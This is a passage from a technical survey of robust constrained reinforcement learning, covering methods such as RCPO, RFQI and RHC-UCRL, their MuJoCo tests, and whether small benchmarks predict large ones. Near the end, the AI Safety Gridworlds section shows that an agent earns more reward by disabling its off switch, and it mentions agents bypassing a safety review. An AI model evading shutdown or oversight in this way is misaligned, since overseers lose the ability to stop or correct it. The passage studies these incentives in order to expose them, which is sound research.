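Other recent methods also avoid adding the two robust values with a fixed weight. RRPO, by Ma and colleagues, adapts CRPO, an earlier non-robust method that improves the reward while the constraints hold and otherwise works on a violated constraint. In a grid world and on Mountain Car, RRPO stayed safe under model error, while CRPO could break the constraint in the worst case. RRPO's near-optimality guarantee matches the best possible rate only if the uncertainty set is small.

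*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to a learner that must explore while an adversary influences the transitions. Its algorithm, RHC-UCRL, uses a rectified penalty, which applies only while the policy violates the constraint. Its total regret and violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, which the paper presents as the first such guarantee for this setting. In the experiments, RHC-UCRL satisfied the constraint almost throughout, unlike the earlier method RH-UCRL. The paper attributes the failure of standard primal-dual methods to the mismatch between the adversary for reward and the adversary for the constraint.

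The inspection robot shows why it helps to switch the penalty off once the threshold is met. With an ordinary weight, extra utility still raises the score beyond the threshold, so at high weights the robot always sets off. A rectified penalty subtracts λ for each unit of utility below the threshold of 0.5 and adds nothing for utility above it. Never setting off then scores 5 − 0.5λ, and setting off with probability 5/9 scores 3.46. Any λ above 3.08 therefore makes setting off with probability 5/9 the best policy, which no ordinary weight can do.

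### A test that separates the methods

A test can distinguish between methods only if its constraint is binding. The tester can check this in advance by running robust value iteration on the reward alone and computing the worst-case utility of the resulting policy, which should fall below the threshold. If several policies tie for the highest worst-case reward, all of them should fall below it.

It also needs different worst cases for reward and utility, and the difference must affect the choice of policy. The current inspection robot problem does not meet the second condition. A designer who assumed that only a quarter of attempts succeed, and then solved an ordinary constrained problem, would also get 5/9, so she would choose the right policy even though she would overestimate the worst-case reward.

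One more action repairs this. Suppose the robot can also set off with an escort. An escorted attempt succeeds with probability exactly 0.25, and the reward for that step is 0.9 instead of 1. Let the nominal success rate of an unescorted attempt be 0.5. Five ways of solving the problem then give these results:

| What the method assumes | Policy at the bench | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility |
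|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Always stay | 5.00 | 0 |
| Nominal model only | Set off alone, 28% | 4.09 | 0.26 |
| Worst model for reward, used for both | Set off alone, 14% | 4.50 | 0.14 |
| Worst model for utility, used for both | Set off alone, 56% | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate worst cases | Set off with escort, 56% | 4.25 | 0.50 |

The first three methods violate the constraint. The fourth satisfies it but loses 0.79 of worst-case reward, because an escort appears to be a waste of money under that method's single model. Only a method that treats the two worst cases separately accounts for the escort also preventing the robot from being away too often.

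In the version of the robot problem with the escort, a weight of 1.5 makes the correct policy one of the maximisers, so a primal-dual method can in principle find it, but no weight does this in the version without the escort. Running both would therefore show whether a failure comes from confusing the two worst cases or from the duality gap. Both versions are small enough to solve by hand.

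## From tables to continuous control

A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no table can store a value for every state. Researchers fit neural networks to samples instead, and lose the exact answers that make the small problems useful. Sun and colleagues tested their algorithm, RCPO, on the three small problems and then on a simulated robot.

### RCPO on a simulated robot

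The robot task is Point Gather, which runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robot earns reward for collecting green apples but may collect only a limited number of red fruit. A neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units chooses its movements. Sun and colleagues trained the network on batches of 50,000 samples, with a discount factor of 0.995 and a constraint threshold of 0.1. They then added Gaussian noise to the environment to create a mismatch. The baselines, PCPO and the older CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), used the same network and settings but do not account for model error.

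In the noisy environment, RCPO earned much more reward than either baseline, and its trained policy met the constraint. The paper does not state how strong the noise was, what it affected or how many training runs there were. The result shows that the method can work beyond tabular problems, but not how much model error it can tolerate.

Much of the test changed along with the problem:

| | Small problems | Point Gather |
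|---|---|---|
| Worst-case model | Exact calculation possible | Learned, with an error ε |
| Model error | Any model in a KL set of radius 0.10 or 0.15 | Gaussian noise |
| Value of a policy | Exact calculation possible | Estimated from samples |
| Constraint | Provable for the whole set | Measured in one noisy environment |
| Baselines | PCPO, robust value iteration | PCPO, CPO |

Gaussian noise is a less severe test than a worst-case disturbance. Noise pushes the robot in all directions, so the errors partly cancel, whereas the worst disturbance for the constraint would push it towards red fruit at every step. A policy could do well under noise and still fail if a steering fault always pulled the robot slightly to one side.

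The noise may also lie outside any KL set. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan point out in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) that MuJoCo is deterministic once the starting state is fixed. Each action then has a single possible next state, so a KL set of any finite radius contains only the nominal model and cannot represent noise. For continuous states, Sun and colleagues suggest describing the worst-case model as a mixture of bell curves, which has spread even if the simulator is deterministic.

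Checking whether a policy meets the constraint takes many episodes. If the threshold of 0.1 means an average of one red fruit in ten episodes, a policy that averages 0.12 per episode breaks it. The excess of 0.02 would reach two standard errors only after about 1,000 episodes.

Sun and colleagues did not compare RCPO with PCPO trained in a noisy simulator, so RCPO's advantage may come simply from training on altered models. Their tests on the small problems also left out a simple baseline.

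### How much of the guarantee survives

For continuous states, Sun and colleagues assume that the learned worst-case model gives a value within ε of the true worst case. The bound on the constraint violation then grows by only ε, not by ε times the horizon.

Nobody can measure ε without knowing the true worst case. Sun and colleagues argue that a large enough neural network can satisfy the assumption, but training may not find the right weights. If the search of the uncertainty set stops too early, it returns a model that is not the worst one, so the policy looks safer than it is.

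Other parts of the theorem are also poorly suited to robots. The bound contains the square root of the number of actions, which is infinite when the robot's movements are continuous. It also contains the ratio M between visit frequencies under different models, which is guaranteed to be finite only if the robot can start in every state. The bound was already very loose for small problems, and a discount factor of 0.995 makes it even looser.

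The practical algorithm also simplifies the problem by replacing reward and utility with linear approximations around the current policy, and the KL distance between policies with a quadratic approximation. RCPO still finds separate worst cases for reward and utility, and its projection step can still start from a policy that breaks the constraint. The Point Gather experiment gives some evidence that these two features work, but the theorem does not guarantee the result.

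### Robust value iteration without a table

Xu and colleagues, who tested their algorithm on the gambler's problem, wrote that high-dimensional control tasks such as those in MuJoCo are not tabular, and that tabular methods, including theirs, cannot solve them. This is true of their algorithm because it draws at least 100 samples for every state, action and step, and a robot described by ten variables, each rounded to ten levels, has ten billion states.

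This does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because a method can keep its update rule without storing values in a table. The same three researchers, with Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, had already done this for robust value iteration in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), which learns from a fixed record of decisions made under the nominal model.

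The obstacle is the minimum over all models in the uncertainty set, since the data come from only one of them. For a total variation set of radius ρ, Panaganti and colleagues rewrite the worst-case next value as

max over η of [ (1−ρ) η − E max(η − V(s′), 0) ]

where E is the average under the nominal model and η is a single number for each state and action. The formula assumes a fail state, such as a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up, whose value is zero under every model. Bankruptcy plays the same role in the gambler's problem.

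RFQI trains one network to output η for every state and action, then trains a second to predict the reward plus the discounted worst-case value, and repeats both steps. Neither step requires samples from an altered robot.

The tests used Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the running Half-Cheetah. The main baseline was FQI, the same method without robustness, trained on the same data. Scores are averages over 20 runs.

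| Change at test time | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

On Cartpole, RFQI scored 75% more than FQI when each action had a 40% chance of being disturbed. But the two methods performed about equally under changes to the Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness, or to the Half-Cheetah's damping or friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the data contained too little information about those properties.

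The theory does not explain the gains on altered robots. If the simulator is deterministic, a stiffer joint moves the next state from one point to another, and the total variation distance between two different points is 1, however close they are. The radius was 0.5 for the Hopper and 0.3 for the Half-Cheetah, so neither set contained the altered robots. The disturbed actions on Cartpole do fall inside the set, because the radius was 0.5 and at least 60% of moves still go as planned.

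The formula suggests heavier discounting as another explanation. With only one possible next state, the best η equals that state's value, and the worst case is (1−ρ)V(s′). RFQI then becomes ordinary FQI with a discount factor of γ(1−ρ). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5 this is 0.495, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 0.1% of its value instead of 90%. The networks fit imperfectly, so the real algorithm will not match this exactly. FQI with a lower discount factor is an obvious baseline, but the experiments used 0.99 for both methods. The effects of discounting and robustness were also hard to separate in the gambler's problem and Frozen Lake.

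RFQI has a guarantee that applies to very large state spaces, because its error bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions that the networks can represent, rather than on the number of states and actions. But the bound is far too loose to be useful for the Hopper. With a million samples and every unknown constant set to 1, the sampling error alone allows a shortfall of about 136,000, even though no value can exceed 100 under the theory's assumptions.

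### Constraints on altered robots

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) found that robust policies outperformed ordinary ones in nine altered MuJoCo environments. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) added constraints in a follow-up, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They first trained a non-robust learner to satisfy constraints on ten tasks. As they changed the simulated bodies, the learner's return fell and its constraint violations grew, so model error can cause constraint failures in continuous control as well as in small tabular problems.

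Their remedy replaces the radius with three altered simulators, such as three pole lengths. The learner acts only in the nominal simulator. After each action, the altered simulators compute the state it would have led to, and the learner takes the lowest estimated return and the highest estimated cost among these outcomes. This keeps the two worst cases separate, as the joint problem requires.

They tested the policies on six tasks, each with nine or ten alterations that the learner had not seen. The highest possible return was 1,000. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, counted as zero if the policy complies. These are the averages for one of their two base algorithms, over five runs:

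| What the training makes robust | Return | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 752 | 0.10 |

The second row matters most for the comparison with small problems. Robustness for return alone raised the return but did not improve constraint satisfaction. This agrees with the inspection robot example, where knowing the worst model for reward is little help in finding the worst model for utility.

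Robust training reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The four tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues present in detail had cost limits of 0.1 or 0.115, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. But on one task, a walker with altered thighs, the robust policies stayed so far below the limit that they may have been too cautious.

Part of the difficulty is that the learner acts only in the nominal simulator. It observes where one altered step would lead but does not continue from there, so it collects little data in states that only an altered robot would reach. Tabular robust value iteration updates those states as well.

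These early results are more useful for seeing how the methods changed than for judging current performance. They also do not show whether Wang and colleagues' robust primal-dual method, which beat a method of this general design on tabular tests, would do the same on robots.

### Whether small tests predict large ones

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this question more for exploration and memory than for safety. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents bsuite, a collection of small tests that works like unit tests for software. Each experiment targets one ability and takes less than 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. Many vary the size of the problem, because a trend across sizes is better evidence about larger problems than a single score.

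One experiment, deep sea, resembles a chain walk. The agent descends an N by N grid, moving left or right at each step. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, but an agent that moves right all N times receives a reward of 1. Random play achieves this with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or about one in 10¹⁵ at N = 50. Osband and colleagues compared three learners on sizes from 10 to 50. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, performed well on the larger grids. Its learning time grew so regularly with grid size that the researchers expect it to handle sizes above 50 too.

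In another experiment, the agent has to remember a single bit for N steps. A learner with a recurrent network, which can carry information from step to step, did well up to N = 30 but no better than chance beyond that, because a training setting limited its look-back to 30 steps. The same setting would probably hurt this learner on any large task that requires a longer memory.

Such a test cannot show whether a given large task needs that ability. Osband and colleagues describe a researcher who improves an agent's exploration and sees no gain on a difficult task. Either the new exploration is poor or exploration was never the obstacle. A small test can show quickly and with little compute whether the new exploration is poor, but whether exploration was the obstacle depends on the large task.

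Laidlaw and colleagues computed exact tables for 155 deterministic problems from large benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen game benchmark and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. The largest have tens of millions of states. They used the tables to calculate what earlier theory predicted for each problem, then compared those predictions with the results of neural-network learners. The earlier bounds predicted success and failure poorly.

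A simpler property did better: whether the agent acts optimally in every state by choosing the action that would be best if all its later moves were random. This is true in about two thirds of the problems. The table compares this property with whether PPO, a popular deep learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps.

| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is optimal | 80 | 24 |
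| The rule is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

Predicting success exactly when the rule is optimal would be right for 116 of the 155 problems (75%), compared with 61% for always predicting success. Laidlaw and colleagues extend the idea to the effective horizon, roughly the number of moves an agent must plan ahead before it can safely assume random play. On four measures, bounds based on this quantity tracked the performance of PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, more closely than earlier bounds did. They also predicted the effects of giving the agent extra rewards or a pre-trained starting policy.

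The rule can also be checked on the small problems. On deep sea, moving right first looks better only if 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ is greater than 0.01/N. This holds at N = 10 but not from N = 12 upwards, so nearly the whole range of sizes is hard in this sense.

Frozen Lake and Strens's chain have random transitions, so Laidlaw and colleagues' results don't cover them, but the comparison is suggestive. On the default 4x4 lake, without discounting or a step limit, the rule picks an optimal action in ten of the eleven cells. In the other, the cell above the corridor between two holes, it aims left instead of up. It wins 78% of games, while an optimal policy wins 82%. On Strens's five-state chain, the rule turns back in the first two states, although going forward is always best. Going forward from the start looks better only if the learner plans at least five moves ahead.

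By this measure, a chain of five states is harder than most of the 155 benchmarks, even though the benchmarks are larger. A small test is therefore more likely to predict results on large problems that need a similar amount of planning. However, the evidence does not yet cover robustness. Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic problems partly because a learner can solve them by finding one good sequence of actions, but a fixed sequence is no use when a robot may slip.

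### What failure on a small grid shows

A small safety test may be more informative when a method fails it than when the method passes. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) present a set of grids no larger than 10x10 as minimal safety checks. They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real environment, but they do not argue that passing makes an algorithm safe.

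Leike and colleagues' grids cover eight problems, including irreversible side effects and safe exploration. Each grid has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. The two differ in half of the problems. Leike and colleagues tested two deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score when it differed from the reward. They also struggled to reach the highest return in the problems where the reward and score were the same.

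Some failures don't depend on the size of the problem, as one grid shows. An agent on its way to a goal must cross a cell with an off switch, which stops it for the rest of the episode half the time. It can disable the switch by making a detour to press a button. The agent receives 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, including steps when it is stopped, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If the direct route takes ten steps, the agent can expect about −30 without pressing the button. If it presses the button, it gets 40 minus the number of steps the detour adds, so disabling the switch is better when the detour adds fewer than 70 steps. In that case, an exact solver would also press the button. More data or a larger network will not help, because the wrong behaviour earns more reward.

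Other failures are less informative. A learner that never reaches the goal on Frozen Lake may need more episodes, and a neural network may fail on a small grid because of a poor learning rate. If an exact solver also behaves badly, the objective is at fault. Otherwise the problem lies in the learning, which may get better or worse at a larger scale. Leike and colleagues expected their agents to fail where the hidden score differed from the reward, because neither agent had a way to handle the difference.

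*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) rebuilds five of the grids as text tasks for software agents and keeps the rewards and safety problems. The off switch becomes a safety review that an agent can bypass when it releases software. The grid about side effects becomes a database migration in which one action irreversibly replaces the data's structure. Researchers can therefore test whether a failure depends on the grid or on the incentives that both versions share.

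### Which conclusions carry over

A counterexample of any size refutes a general claim. The two-state problem of Ma and colleagues, for example, proves that a duality gap can exist in robust constrained problems, so no theorem can rule it out for all larger ones. To have the gap, a particular large problem must contain the small one, including its choices, possible model errors and constraint.

A larger problem built from copies of the counterexample can lose its difficulty if the copies share one constraint. Suppose that ten of the inspection robots work at separate benches and the threshold of 0.5 applies to their average utility. If six always set off and four always stay, the average worst-case utility is still 0.5, but the average worst-case reward rises from 3.46 to 3.67 and the duality gap disappears.

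Surface similarity between tasks doesn't ensure that results transfer either. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym, a set of MuJoCo tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without crashing into unsafe areas, much like a player on Frozen Lake. But the best policy on Frozen Lake's default ice relies on walls that block movement and on never slipping backwards, so it would transfer only to a robot with similar protection. The jagged value function of the gambler's problem likewise depends on bets that pay out exactly.

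Failures that follow from a method's definition often carry over from small tables to continuous control. For example, a KL uncertainty set cannot add outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model, however many states there are.

Rankings of algorithms on tabular problems need to be tested again in continuous control. PCPO is the only baseline that Sun and colleagues used both on tabular problems and on Point Gather, so their results compare only one pair of methods in both settings. Rankings can also change between control tasks. Panaganti and colleagues compared RFQI with soft-robust methods, which average over several models instead of taking the worst. On Cartpole the soft-robust method did about as well as RFQI, but on the MuJoCo robots it did so poorly that they left it out of most comparisons. Mankowitz and colleagues, however, found a soft-robust version nearly as good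 as their best method, with a return of 723 against 734. The two studies used different base algorithms, which may matter more than the choice between the average and the worst case.

A radius does not transfer from one problem to another either, even when both use the same distance. At a KL radius of 0.1, a coin's probability of heads can fall from 0.6 to 0.378. If a robot's next position follows a bell curve, the same radius lets the average shift by up to 0.45 standard deviations. If ten independent variables all shift equally, each can shift by only 0.14 standard deviations, because the KL distances add up. Panaganti and colleagues chose their radii by trying values from 0.2 to 0.6, and the best value differed between robots.

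Sample counts carry over to large problems least well of all. One classical bound for deterministic problems is the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. For a game with ten million states, 18 actions and 200 steps, that is 36 billion steps of experience. PPO solved 95 of Laidlaw and colleagues' 155 benchmarks within 5 million steps, too few to visit each of ten million states. Learners can succeed on large problems without visiting most of the states, but a constraint may depend on the states they never visited.
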